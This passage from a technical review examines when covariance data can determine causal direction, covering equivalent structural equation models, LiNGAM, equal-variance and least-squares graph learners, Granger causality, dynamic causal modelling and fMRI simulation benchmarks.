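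The arrows in a partly directed graph depend on the assumption that no common cause is missing. In A → B ← C, a hidden common cause of A and B and another of B and C would produce the same covariances as the two arrows. The zero correlation between A and C would still be evidence that B drives neither of them, but not that they drive B. The arrow from region 4 to region 5 is more secure. If those two regions were linked only by a hidden common cause, region 5 would be uncorrelated with region 2. The diagram instead implies that regions 2 and 5 are correlated and that the correlation disappears when one controls for region 4.

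### The same problem in psychometrics

Psychologists who used SEMs reached similar conclusions by working directly with covariances. In 1986, Ingeborg Stelzl published four rules for generating equivalent models, which Soonmook Lee and Scott Hershberger simplified into a replacement rule in 1990. Roughly, the rule allows reversing the arrow X → Y, or replacing it with a correlation between the two error terms, if X and Y have the same other causes. In a diagram without loops or correlated errors, this condition ensures that reversing the arrow neither creates nor removes an unshielded collider.

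Chen and Pearl point out that the rule can fail when some errors are already correlated. In their counterexample, Z drives both X and Y, X drives Y, and a hidden cause links X to a fourth variable, W. The rule allows replacing X → Y with a correlation between the errors of X and Y. But controlling for Y makes Z and W correlated in the original diagram and leaves them uncorrelated in the new one, so a researcher could tell the two apart.

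In 1993 MacCallum et al. examined 53 published applications of SEMs and found that equivalent models were routinely available, often in large numbers. Almost none of the empirical studies mentioned them. In three cases they examined in detail, these rival models often explained the same data in a meaningful way.

It is harder to check whether two brain diagrams fit equally well, because many contain loops, which Verma and Pearl's rule does not cover. Bentler and Satorra propose a numerical test that fits one model, treats its implied covariance matrix as data, and checks whether the other model reproduces it. The result applies near the fitted coefficients but not necessarily elsewhere.

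In the best-fit diagram of Bullmore et al., we can reverse every arrow in the loop IPL → VEC → PFC → SMA → IPL without changing the fit. For example, we can solve the equation VEC = 0.61 IPL + error for IPL, which gives IPL = 1.64 VEC − 1.64 error, and read the result as an arrow from VEC to IPL. Doing the same for the other equations in the loop reverses the remaining arrows. This only rearranges the equations, so the covariances are identical and the errors are still independent. The skeleton changes too, because the arrow from IFG to IPL becomes an arrow from IFG to SMA. One reason to prefer the original is that the product of its coefficients around the loop is 0.048, so the influence fades quickly. In the reversed loop, the influence would grow about 21-fold on each trip and the activity would never settle.

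### Fully connected diagrams

The ambiguity is greatest when an arrow connects every pair of variables. If we put *p* variables in any order and draw an arrow from each one to all the later ones, the diagram has as many parameters as the covariance matrix has distinct entries, and regressing each variable on all the earlier ones reproduces the matrix exactly. Since every pair is connected, there are no unshielded colliders, and all *p*! orderings are equivalent. That makes six equivalent diagrams for three variables, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten.

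Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, show how much the coefficients can differ between two equivalent models. In their example, the correlations are 0.10 between X and M, 0.47 between M and Y, and 0.74 between X and Y. X comes first in both diagrams, but M drives Y in one and Y drives M in the other.

| Path | M drives Y | Y drives M |
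|---|---|---|
| X → M | 0.10 | −0.55 |
| X → Y | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Between M and Y | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Indirect effect of X | 0.04 (on Y, through M) | 0.65 (on M, through Y) |

Cintron and Thoemmes report that journal reviewers sometimes ask authors to reverse an arrow in this way, expecting the correct model to have the larger or more significant indirect effect. If M drives Y here, this test leads them to the wrong model. The path from X to M also changes sign, although neither its direction nor the data has changed. This happens because a path coefficient measures an effect with the other direct causes held fixed, and Y is a direct cause of M in only one of the diagrams.

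If hidden common causes are allowed, each pair of the three variables can have an arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams, or 25 without the two that form loops. If a pair can have both an arrow and a hidden common cause, Cintron and Thoemmes count 109 diagrams compatible with the same correlations. In 84 of these, the coefficients can't be estimated without further assumptions.

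### Why better fit and more data do not help

Equivalent models can produce exactly the same covariance matrices, so they reach the same minimum of the fit function *F* on any dataset. They also have the same number of parameters. The chi-square test therefore gives them the same P value, and scores such as the Akaike information criterion penalise them equally.

*Parental Emotion Regulation, Psychological Distress, and Family Involvement in Education*, a recent study of Chilean caregivers, compared a model in which distress affects involvement in a child's education with one in which involvement affects distress. Emotion regulation came first in both. The two models had the same scores on the Akaike criterion (4891.46) and the similar Bayesian information criterion (4921.96). The study correctly concluded that these scores could not favour either direction.

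Collecting more data makes the estimated covariances more precise, but the equivalent models can all reproduce even the true covariances. With a million samples from y = 2x + e, the forward slope would be very close to 2 and the reversed slope very close to 0.4, and we still wouldn't know which direction was correct. Testing on new data from the same source doesn't help, because both models predict the same distribution. Choosing between them requires information beyond the covariances, such as an intervention, known timing or a further assumption about the errors.

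More data helps distinguish *near-equivalent* models, which imply slightly different covariances. If both paths are 0.2, a chain implies a correlation of 0.04 between A and C, and a collider implies zero. Detecting a correlation of 0.04 with a significance test even half the time takes about 2,400 independent samples, far more than most of the fMRI studies described earlier had. Marrelec and Giron found a similar problem with the two diagrams of Bullmore et al. They generated 1,000 covariance matrices from the theoretically preferred diagram and tested them against the constraints of the best-fit diagram. The overall test rejected this wrong diagram in only 1% of cases. When they generated the data from the best-fit diagram instead, the test rejected the preferred one in 53%.

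### Unknown coefficients and wrong directions

For equivalent models without loops or hidden causes, the data determine the coefficients once the diagram is given, but they don't determine which diagram is correct. Solus (2026), in *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program*, treats distinguishing models and identifying parameters as separate tasks. In models with loops or hidden causes, a coefficient may be impossible to identify even when the diagram is known.

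Feedback between two variables is the simplest case. Let x = ay + e₁ and y = bx + e₂, with independent errors. The model has four parameters (two paths and two error variances), but the data supply only two variances and one covariance. For the matrix at the start of this section, any pair of paths that satisfies

$$a = \frac{2-b}{5-2b}$$

fits perfectly, provided *b* isn't 2.5. Setting *b* to 2 gives *a* = 0, the original model, and setting *b* to 0 gives *a* = 0.4, its reversal. Between them lies, for example, *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.33, in which each variable drives the other. With *b* = 2.2, *a* is −0.33, so y suppresses x. So even someone who knew for certain that two regions influence each other could not learn from their covariances alone how strong either influence is, or whether it is positive.

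A hidden common cause can also make it impossible to determine the strength of a single arrow from a correlation. Chen and Pearl use the example of elite colleges and salaries. People attend college before they earn the salary, so the direction is clear, but able students are more likely both to get into elite colleges and to earn well later. With both variables standardised, their correlation is the sum of the causal effect and the part due to ability. A correlation of 0.5 could be 0.5 + 0, 0.2 + 0.3, or infinitely many other sums.

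If the researcher leaves the common cause out of the model, the data can clearly favor the wrong direction. Suppose that A drives B with a path coefficient of 0.6 and B drives C with a coefficient of only 0.1, while a hidden cause adds 0.4 to the covariance of B and C. If all the variances are 1, the correlations are 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.06 between A and C. With 200 samples, 0.06 is not significantly different from zero, and the expected chi-square value for the collider A → B ← C is well under the rejection threshold. The chain A → B → C fits badly because it implies a correlation of 0.30 between A and C. The researcher would wrongly conclude that C drives B.

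The test strongly favours one diagram over the other, so the two models are not equivalent. A much larger sample would probably reject the collider too, because 0.06 would then differ significantly from zero. But adding an arrow between A and C would produce a fully connected diagram, which fits perfectly whatever the order of the variables. *Developmental cognitive neuroscience using latent change score models* warns that omitted variables can reverse the apparent direction of influence even in studies that measure people repeatedly.

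### Influences that cancel

Inferring directions from colliders also requires assuming that uncorrelated variables have no causal connection. This assumption can fail when effects cancel. Suppose A raises C directly, with a path coefficient of +1. A also raises B with a coefficient of +1, and B lowers C with a coefficient of −1. The indirect effect of A on C is 1 × −1 = −1, which exactly cancels the direct effect. A and C are then uncorrelated even though A directly causes C.

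If A and the errors all have variance 1, then B and C each have variance 2 and their covariance is −1. The collider A → B ← C reproduces these values exactly, with a path of 1 from A to B and a path of −0.5 from C to B. It has one fewer arrow than the true diagram, so a score that penalises extra parameters would rank it higher, even though it omits the direct influence of A on C and reverses the arrow between B and C.

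*Faithfulness* is the assumption that such exact cancellation does not happen, so a real connection always produces a statistical dependence. Without it, a missing correlation would not be evidence of a missing arrow. Verma and Pearl concede that one can always choose coefficients that produce misleading independences. But they cite a result by Peter Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable assumptions, such coefficients have probability zero, just as a randomly chosen number has no chance of being exactly −1.

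With limited data, though, the cancellation need not be exact. With 200 independent samples, any correlation between about −0.14 and 0.14 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and many combinations of coefficients give a value in that range. Marrelec and Benali also make an exception for systems in which an underlying constraint ties the coefficients together. A system that keeps a quantity stable is an obvious candidate, because it works by opposing disturbances. In a house with a good thermostat, the heating rises as the weather gets colder and the indoor temperature hardly changes, so the indoor and outdoor temperatures may be almost uncorrelated even though cold weather would chill the house if the heating stayed fixed. Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019) note in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* that the brain has inhibitory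 as well as excitatory feedback. Near-cancellation is therefore a real possibility there.

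## Assumptions that let data decide the direction

Standard SEM cannot distinguish between equivalent diagrams because each can meet all of its assumptions and produce the same covariances. Researchers can infer a direction by adding an assumption that only one of the diagrams can meet. This assumption may concern the shape or size of the errors, the form of the effects, the timing of the signals, or where an outside stimulus enters. The inferred direction is then only as reliable as the added assumption, which the data can only partly test.

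### Errors that are not normally distributed

Suppose x and e are independent coin tosses, each worth 1 or −1, and y = x + e. Then var(x) is 1, var(y) is 2 and their covariance is 1. An arrow from y to x reproduces these numbers exactly. Regressing x on y gives a slope of 0.5, and the residual, x − 0.5y, is uncorrelated with y. But the residual still depends on y, because it is 0 when y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when y is 0.

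| x | e | y | Residual x − 0.5y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

In the reversed model, the residual is zero whenever y is 2 or −2 and never zero when y is 0, so it depends on y even though the two are uncorrelated. This violates the model's requirement that the error be independent of y. In the true direction, the residual is y − x, which equals e and is independent of x.

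With normally distributed variables, this clue disappears. If we plot e against x, the four outcomes are the corners of a square. Switching to y and the residual turns the square by 45 degrees and stretches it into a diamond, where the value of one coordinate limits the possible values of the other. If x and e are normal with equal variances, the plot is instead a round cloud, which looks the same after any turn, so the residual is as independent of y as e was of x. Only the normal distribution has this property.

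*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) uses this asymmetry in a method for any number of variables, called LiNGAM. The method assumes linear effects, no loops ("acyclic"), and errors that are independent of each other, continuous and not normal ("non-Gaussian"). (Coin tosses aren't continuous, so they only illustrate the idea.) Under these assumptions, enough data will determine every arrow and every coefficient. LiNGAM also doesn't need faithfulness, so in principle it can handle a cause whose direct and indirect effects cancel.

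To estimate the model, LiNGAM rearranges **y** = *K***y** + **e** into **e** = (*I* − *K*)**y**, so each error is a weighted sum of the observed signals. *Independent component analysis* (ICA), which is also used to separate the voices of several people talking in one room, searches for weighted sums that are independent of each other. It recovers the rows of *I* − *K*, but not their order or scale. LiNGAM determines both from the ones on the diagonal of *I* − *K*.

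Suppose the truth is y = 2x + e and ICA returns the rows (−4, 2) and (3, 0), with the weight on x first. In this order the diagonal contains a zero, so LiNGAM swaps the rows. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry then gives

$$I-K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only non-zero entry of *K* is the path from x to y, with a coefficient of 2. With real data, no entry is exactly zero. LiNGAM therefore chooses the row order that keeps the diagonal entries large, then the variable order that comes closest to a diagram without loops. Shimizu and colleagues warn that ICA can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so different starting points may give different diagrams.

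LiNGAM needs more data when the errors are closer to Gaussian. This is a concern in fMRI, where Sanchez-Romero and colleagues describe the signals as only mildly non-Gaussian. They add that the filters researchers use to remove slow drifts typically weaken or destroy this non-Gaussianity.

Hidden common causes are a more serious problem, because they make the errors dependent. Sometimes this dependence can be detected, because neither direction leaves an independent residual. But suppose a barometer tracks air pressure almost perfectly, while the severity of a storm depends on air pressure and other things. The barometer reading is practically the same variable as the pressure, so LiNGAM would output an arrow from the barometer to the storm. *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models in the presence of confounding latent variables* (Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen, 2006) extended the approach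 to models with hidden variables, but no analysis of the barometer and storm data alone could distinguish a perfect barometer from the pressure itself.

LiNGAM assumes that one model generated every sample, so pooling people or recordings with different coefficients can also produce wrong results. Tanaka, Shimizu and Washio (2014), in *A Bayesian estimation approach to analyze non-Gaussian data-generating processes with latent classes*, simulated pairs of variables in which the direction was always the same but the data came from two to six hidden groups. An earlier method designed for such mixtures found the right direction in 646 to 762 of every 1,000 datasets, compared with about 500 for guessing. Their method, which also estimates the number of groups, found the right direction in 908 to 981.

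Shimizu and colleagues propose tests that can reveal some violations of the assumptions. They also concede that observational data can never fully confirm them.

### Comparing two directions for one pair

For a single pair, a researcher can skip ICA and ask which direction makes the data more probable. Hyvärinen and Smith (2013), in *Pairwise Likelihood Ratios for Estimation of Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models*, rescale both variables to variance 1 and compare y = ρx + d with x = ρy + e, where ρ is the correlation. With many samples, the log of the likelihood ratio, per sample, approaches

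$$R = \big[H(y) + H(e/\sigma)\big] - \big[H(x) + H(d/\sigma)\big]$$

Here σ is the residual's standard deviation, which is the same in both models. *H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For a given variance, a normal distribution has the highest entropy. A positive *R* favours x → y. The method therefore chooses the direction in which the cause and the residual, taken together, are further from normal. Hyvärinen and Smith show that the cause and the residual are also closer to independent in that direction.

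Estimating the distributions is hard with few samples, so they also derive simpler measures. One of them uses kurtosis, E[x⁴] − 3 for a standardised variable, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive for one with frequent extreme values. If x drives y, then

$$\rho\,E[x^3y - xy^3] = \mathrm{kurt}(x)\,(\rho^2-\rho^4)$$

If y drives x instead, the result is −kurt(y)(ρ² − ρ⁴). Since ρ² is larger than ρ⁴, the sign of the result gives the direction if we know the sign of the kurtosis.

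This is easiest to see with signals that are usually near zero and occasionally very large. If x drives y, the two are large together mainly because x was large. Since ρ is less than 1, y is then typically less extreme than x. Cubing exaggerates extremes, so x³y is larger on average than xy³.

The coin tosses show why the sign of the kurtosis matters. A coin toss has no extreme values, and its kurtosis is −2. For y = x + e the measure is −0.5, so a researcher who assumed positive kurtosis would wrongly draw the arrow from y to x. Hyvärinen and Smith expect positive kurtosis in most applications and correct for the sign when it is negative.

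A similar measure, ρE[x²y − xy²], uses skewness, which is positive if the distribution has a longer tail of high values than of low ones. Hyvärinen and Smith first flip the sign of any variable with negative skewness. They suggest that resting fMRI signals may all be positively skewed, because activation produces large values more often than inhibition does, but they say this needs checking. For real data, they recommend functions that grow more slowly than squares and cubes, which a few outliers can dominate.

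In large samples, independent measurement noise drops out of the averages E[x³y − xy³] and E[x²y − xy²]. But it still affects the scaling to variance 1, and Hyvärinen and Smith note that the measures tolerate noise well only if both variables are equally noisy. Suppose x drives y with a correlation of 0.8, and we record y perfectly but x with noise. Once the noise variance exceeds 56% of the variance of x itself, both measures change sign and the inferred direction reverses. The variable we measure better tends to look like the cause.

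A whole network can be oriented by finding the undirected connections with partial correlations and then orienting each one separately. This is quick, but comparing two variables at a time does not account for a third variable that drives both. Another method is to find a variable that appears to be the cause in all its comparisons, remove its effect from the others by regression, and repeat with the remaining variables. This gives a causal order for the network if it has no loops.

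ICA alone can't distinguish a loop from its reversal, but Hyvärinen and Smith also prove that only one of the two is possible if every coefficient lies between −1 and 1 and the activity settles. In the best-fit diagram of Bullmore et al., the limit on coefficients would rule out the reversed loop, whose four coefficients all exceed 1.

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues designed FASK (fast adjacency skewness) for brain networks with feedback. FASK finds the skeleton and then compares how closely two signals agree when X is above its mean with how closely they agree when Y is above its mean. If X drives Y and both are positively skewed, high values of X raise Y. Y can also be high because of its own error, and then the two signals agree less closely. FASK therefore draws X → Y if the agreement is closer when X is high. Before applying this rule, it draws arrows in both directions if the correlation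 changes significantly both when the data are restricted to high values of X and when they are restricted to high values of Y.

An older measure, Patel's tau, treats each region as active at moments when its signal exceeds a threshold and inactive otherwise. Bielczyk and colleagues explain that if X drives Y, Y should usually be active when X is, but may also be active without X. So P(Y|X), the probability that Y is active given that X is, should exceed P(X|Y). For example, if X is active 10% of the time, Y 20% and both 8%, then P(Y|X) is 0.8 and P(X|Y) is 0.4, which suggests that X drives Y.

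But both probabilities have the same numerator, the 8% of images in which both regions are active, so which one is larger depends only on which region is active more often. Changing a threshold can therefore reverse the answer. The inference also fails if the cause is often active without triggering its effect.

### Equal error variances and least-squares learners

Covariances can determine direction if we know enough about the error variances. Take the matrix from the previous section, with variances of 1 for x and 5 for y and a covariance of 2. If x drives y, both error variances are 1. If y drives x, then y has no cause in the model, so its error variance is its full variance of 5, while the error variance of x is 0.2. If we knew that the two error variances were equal, we could rule out y → x.

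In *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, Peters and Bühlmann (2012) proved that the covariances determine every arrow and coefficient if the effects are linear, the errors are normal with equal variances, and the diagram has no loops or hidden common causes. The result also holds when the error variances differ, as long as their ratios are known.

Their method searches for the diagram with the best penalised likelihood under this assumption. In simulated sparse networks of 20 variables with 1,000 samples, its diagrams had an average error of 2.7, counting most wrong connections as 1 and reversed arrows as 2. Two standard methods that leave ambiguous arrows undirected, the PC algorithm and greedy equivalence search, scored 10.1 and 8.7. On a system with cancelling effects like the one described earlier, the new method found the right diagram in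 all 100 datasets, whereas both standard methods drew the same false collider every time.

Those simulations met the assumption exactly. Peters and Bühlmann then drew the error variances at random from between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, in networks of ten variables. Even with *a* at 0.9, their method did no worse than the PC algorithm. Researchers can also check the assumption against the data, because a model with a single error variance has fewer free parameters and will fit worse if the variances differ. With *a* at 0.4, the equal-variance model scored better than the unrestricted one in only 7% of datasets.

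Others have tried to relax the assumption. Peña (2018), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Dependent Errors Having Equal Variances*, extends the proof to some models with dependent errors, but adds that researchers must judge whether equal variances are plausible in each field. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) notes that one earlier attempt to allow different variances still required them to be almost equal.

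A popular family of graph-learning programs depends on similar information, though less openly. Waxman, Butler and Djurić (2024), in *DAGMA-DCE*, describe how these programs work. Instead of testing diagrams one by one, a program called NOTEARS adjusts all the coefficients gradually, as one trains a neural network. It minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the number or size of the connections, subject to the constraint

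$$h(K) = \mathrm{tr}\big(e^{K \circ K}\big) - p = 0$$

where *K* ∘ *K* contains the squared coefficients and *p* is the number of variables. The matrix exponential adds up routes of every length, and its trace counts those that return to their starting point, so *h* is zero only if there are no loops. For two variables with coefficients *a* and *b* in opposite directions, *h* is 2cosh(*ab*) − 2, which is zero only if *a* or *b* is zero. DAGMA replaces this function with one based on a determinant and can run up to ten times as fast.

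The constraint on loops forces the program to choose a direction for each pair, and the squared error decides which. For our matrix, the total residual variance is 2 if x drives y and 5.2 if y drives x, so least squares chooses x → y. Now multiply y by 0.2, as if we had changed its units:

| Scale | Total for x → y | Total for y → x | Least squares chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 | x → y |
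| y multiplied by 0.2 | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | y → x |
| Both scaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | Neither |

With two variables, the direction chosen by least squares is always from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger variance, so changing the units of one variable can reverse it.

This rule nevertheless did well on standard tests, for a reason identified in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021). A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of directed connections without loops. Most tests use simulated data with randomly drawn coefficients, commonly between 0.5 and 2 in size. Two thirds of these exceed 1 and amplify the variance they pass on, so variance builds up from causes to effects. The paper measures this with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable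 to a higher-variance one, with ties counting half. The value expected by chance is 0.5, and the paper's simulated networks averaged above 0.94.

They then wrote a deliberately crude program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS and a related learner, GOLEM. When they scaled every variable to variance 1, the crude program did no better than regressing in a random order, and NOTEARS and GOLEM recovered neither the true diagram nor its set of equivalent diagrams. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance.

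Standardising the data doesn't remove every such clue. In a simulated chain with coefficients of 2 and error variances of 1, the correlation is 0.89 between the first two variables and 0.98 between the second and third, because variance accumulates along the chain and each new error is a smaller share of it. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) exploited this pattern in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise*. They sorted variables by *R*², the share of a variable's variance that all the others can explain, and this matched or beat established methods on common simulations. Nobody knows how often real systems have this pattern, so a high score on such simulations is weak evidence that a program can find directions in real data.

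Measuring everything in the same units doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Reisach and colleagues, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause. The scale of an SAE feature is also partly a convention, because one can double its activations and halve its decoder vector without changing the reconstruction.

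### Curved effects with additive noise

If effects are nonlinear, one can often find the direction even with normal errors. Suppose y = f(x) + e, where f is not a straight line and e is independent of x. Then one usually cannot write x as a function of y plus an error independent of y. Peters and Bühlmann note that the exceptions are the linear case with normal errors and a few unusual combinations of functions and errors.

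Bielczyk and colleagues illustrate the idea with the age and length of fish. If we predict length from age, the errors are about equally large at every age. If we predict age from length, the errors are small for short fish and large for long ones. The larger errors for long fish make sense if growth slows with age, since a long fish might then be almost any adult age. The error is independent of the cause only in the model where age affects length.

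The test fails if the size of the error depends on the cause even in the true direction, for example if length varies more among old fish than young ones. It also loses power as the curve approaches a straight line. A curved measuring scale can create a similar problem because it distorts the signal and the error together, though one extension allows for such distortion in the effect. As with LiNGAM, a hidden common cause can make both directions fail or make the wrong one look right.

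### Order in time

Causes precede their effects, so researchers can also use the order of the samples, which the standard SEM ignores. The economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on prediction. One predicts a signal y from its own past, and then adds the past of another signal, x:

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + b\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

If the past of x significantly improves the prediction of y, then x *Granger-causes* y. The test can succeed in both directions, so the method allows feedback. The conclusion is causal only if the model includes everything else that affects both signals. If a hidden source reaches x one image before it reaches y, the past of x will help predict y even if x has no effect on y.

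A lagged SEM combines influences from the previous image with influences within the same image:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = K\mathbf{y}_t + \Phi\mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \mathbf{e}_t$$

The lagged paths in Φ can reveal the direction of a same-image path by creating an unshielded collider. Suppose each region depends on its own previous value and x drives y within an image. Then $y_t$ has two causes, $x_t$ and $y_{t-1}$, with no arrow between them. Reversing the same-image arrow would make $x_t$ the collider instead and change the covariances. But if each region's previous value can also drive the other region, an arrow connects every pair of variables, and the two directions again fit the covariances equally well.

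GIMME (group iterative multiple model estimation) fits a model of this kind to many people. It searches for arrows that enough individuals share, then adds more for each person. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues required an arrow to appear in 50% or 60% of the individual diagrams. They put the practical limit at around 15 regions because the search becomes too slow with more.

Slow sampling is the main difficulty with using timing in fMRI. In the simulations of Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, an influence takes about 50 milliseconds to pass between regions, near the slow end of realistic values. The simulated scanner takes an image every 1.2 seconds, 24 times as long, so most of the influence appears within a single image. The delay of the blood response also varies between regions, with a standard deviation of half a second, ten times the neural delay. This variation can reverse the direction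 that Granger's test finds.

Scanning faster helps only if these blood delays don't hide the order of the neural activity. Some researchers first estimate the neural signals by removing the blood response, but this adds uncertainty. Bielczyk and colleagues cite a study in which Granger causality mostly identified major arteries and veins as causal hubs. They attribute this to the pulse, which reaches different parts of the brain at different times.

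### Known inputs

In a task experiment, the researcher knows in advance that the stimulus affects the brain and not the reverse. Suppose a picture, u, enters the network at region x. If x drives y, the diagram is u → x → y, and y responds to the picture. If y drives x, the diagram is u → x ← y, and y doesn't respond. Without u, the two directions are equivalent, but with it they form a chain and a collider, which imply different covariances. However, if the picture may also reach y by another route, both diagrams can have an arrow between every pair, and the covariances no longer distinguish them.

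*Dynamic causal modelling* (DCM) uses known inputs in a model of activity over time. Bielczyk and colleagues give the equation for its original form:

$$\dot{\mathbf{z}} = \Big(A + \sum_j u_j B_j\Big)\mathbf{z} + C\mathbf{u}$$

Here **z** is the neural activity in each region, **ż** is its rate of change and **u** contains the experimental inputs. *A* holds the connections between regions, and *C* specifies where each input enters. Each matrix $B_j$ describes how input *j*, such as an instruction to pay attention, strengthens or weakens the connections. A second set of equations converts neural activity into a BOLD signal. These equations have separate parameters for each region, so DCM can attribute a late signal to slow blood flow instead of late neural activity.

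In dynamic causal modelling (DCM), the researcher lists several candidate models, such as one with an arrow from x to y and one with the arrow reversed. DCM fits each model using a prior that every connection is close to zero, then gives it a score that rewards close fit and penalises complexity. The candidates may include feedback, but the original method can handle only a few regions.

The result depends heavily on the list of candidate models. If the correct model isn't on it, the comparison will select a wrong one, and with poor data it may select the simplest model even if that model is wrong. Bielczyk and colleagues therefore advise including a model with no connections and checking how much of the variance the selected model explains. DCM scores aren't comparable between models with different regions, so they can't show that an omitted region drives two of the included ones. Resting-state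 scans have no known input, so versions of DCM for such data rely on assumptions about spontaneous activity instead.

The table lists these assumptions, with the ways in which each can fail.

| Assumption | What it identifies | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear effects, no loops, independent non-normal errors (LiNGAM) | Every arrow and coefficient | Nearly normal errors, measurement noise, mixed groups, hidden common causes |
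| Skewed or extreme-valued signals (pairwise measures, FASK) | The direction of each connection in a known skeleton | Wrong sign of skewness or kurtosis, unequal measurement noise, filtering, common causes of the pair |
| Linear effects, no loops, equal error variances | Every arrow and coefficient | Unequal variances, a change of units, hidden common causes |
| Curved effects with additive errors | Every arrow in a diagram without loops | Nearly straight effects with normal errors, errors whose size depends on the cause, hidden common causes |
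| Causes precede effects by at least one sample (Granger causality) | Lagged influences, including feedback | Slow sampling, blood delays that differ between regions, a hidden source that reaches one region first |
| Inputs that enter at known places (DCM) | The best of the listed models, including feedback | Inputs that also enter elsewhere, a list without the true model, omitted regions that drive several others |

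## Tests of direction recovery in fMRI

Researchers need recordings from a system whose connections they know to measure how often a method gets directions right. Nobody has a complete map of which regions influence which in a living human brain, so most tests use simulated scans. The researcher specifies a network, simulates its neural activity and blood response, adds noise, and gives each method only the resulting signals.

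### Twenty-eight simulated conditions

Stephen Smith and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind, *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011). They simulated 28 conditions, with 50 artificial subjects in each, and compared 38 procedures. The signals and the true networks are available on FMRIB's *NetSim* web page, and later studies often reuse them.

Hyvärinen and Smith describe how the simulator works. Each region has an external input that switches on and off at random, staying on for 2.5 seconds on average and off for 10. The neural activity **z** then follows a simple version of the DCM equation:

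$$\dot{\mathbf{z}} = \sigma A\mathbf{z} + C\mathbf{u}$$

Here **u** holds the inputs, and *C* specifies where they enter, usually one input per region. The off-diagonal entries of *A* are the connections the methods have to find. Its diagonal entries are −1, so activity decays when the input stops, at a rate set by σ. A model of the blood vessels turns this activity into a BOLD signal, with a delay that differs between regions, and the simulator adds measurement noise. Most conditions have one image every three seconds for ten minutes, or 200 images per subject.

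The networks had 5, 10, 15 or 50 regions, and the scans lasted from 2.5 to 250 minutes. Some conditions added a complication, such as inputs shared by several regions, a signal common to the whole brain, two-way connections, or connection strengths that changed during the scan.

Smith and colleagues found it much easier to detect which regions are connected than to find the direction of the connections. They report that partial correlation and several related methods detected connections with high sensitivity when the data were good, while methods that use time lags, such as Granger causality, did very poorly. For estimating direction, they call Patel's tau "reasonably successful". They did not test the standard SEM, as Bielczyk and colleagues point out, so the study has no accuracy figure for it.

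Later authors describe the same results more negatively. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues write that none of the tested methods was useful for determining direction. In *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions*, Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011) call the results disappointing because no method could reliably find connections and determine their directions without many errors.

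Granger causality was at chance for direction and Patel's tau was above 50%, so the disagreement is mostly about how accurate a useful method has to be. Over 50 subjects with five arrows each, a method that orients two arrows in three correctly would get about 167 of 250 right, while guessing would get about 125. That gap is far too large to be luck. But if the method's errors are independent, it would orient all five arrows correctly in only 13% of subjects. Its results would contain real information about direction, but a diagram based on one person's scan would be unreliable. Patel's tau is better described as providing some information about direction than as producing reliable diagrams for individuals, so "reasonably successful" is fair only in comparison with the other methods.

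The most striking damage came from badly drawn regions. In one condition the simulator mixed the regions' signals with each other, and in another it mixed in unrelated signals. Smith and colleagues found inaccurate regions "extremely damaging" and advised great caution with results based on anatomical atlases. For example, if two unconnected regions have independent signals of equal variance, and the boundaries are drawn so that each measured signal is 0.8 of the right region plus 0.2 of the other, the measured signals have a correlation of 0.47. Controlling for other regions won't remove this correlation, because no third region caused it.

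### Pooled scans and different filters

One response was to use more data. In *Six problems for causal inference from fMRI* (2010), Ramsey, Halchenko and colleagues had already looked for structure shared by a group of people, rather than a separate diagram for each person. Their procedures had to handle unknown variation in the delay between neural activity and the blood response, and brain regions that researchers could identify in only some people. They aimed to recover only the feed-forward part of a network that may also contain feedback.

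Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour then applied a multi-subject search to the 28 conditions, estimating each network from random groups of ten subjects. They reported that it found the connections and most of the directions. Hyvärinen and Smith object that pooling subjects makes the task easier, at least if the subjects are similar. The simulated subjects in each condition are very similar, because they have the same network with slightly different connection strengths. Real people may differ more, and pooling people with different connection strengths can itself produce wrong directions.

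Smith and colleagues had used a Butterworth filter to remove slow drifts from the signals. Ramsey, Sanchez-Romero and Glymour later found that this filter caused most of the poor accuracy of the methods that rely on non-normal distributions. Without it, or with a filter from the widely used FSL software instead, several of these methods came close to perfect accuracy in many conditions. A filter replaces each value with a weighted sum of values from many moments, and sums of many values tend towards a normal distribution. Filtering can therefore remove the non-normality that these methods use to infer direction, without visibly damaging the signals.

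Hyvärinen and Smith tested their pairwise measures on the same simulations, one subject at a time. These measures beat Patel's tau and LiNGAM in every condition, although in two conditions every method was so close to chance that the comparison means little. The pairwise measures did extremely well in most conditions. They did worse when connections ran both ways, when connection strengths changed, and when one input was much stronger than the rest. Every method was close to chance in three of the four conditions with short scans of 2.5 or 5 minutes.

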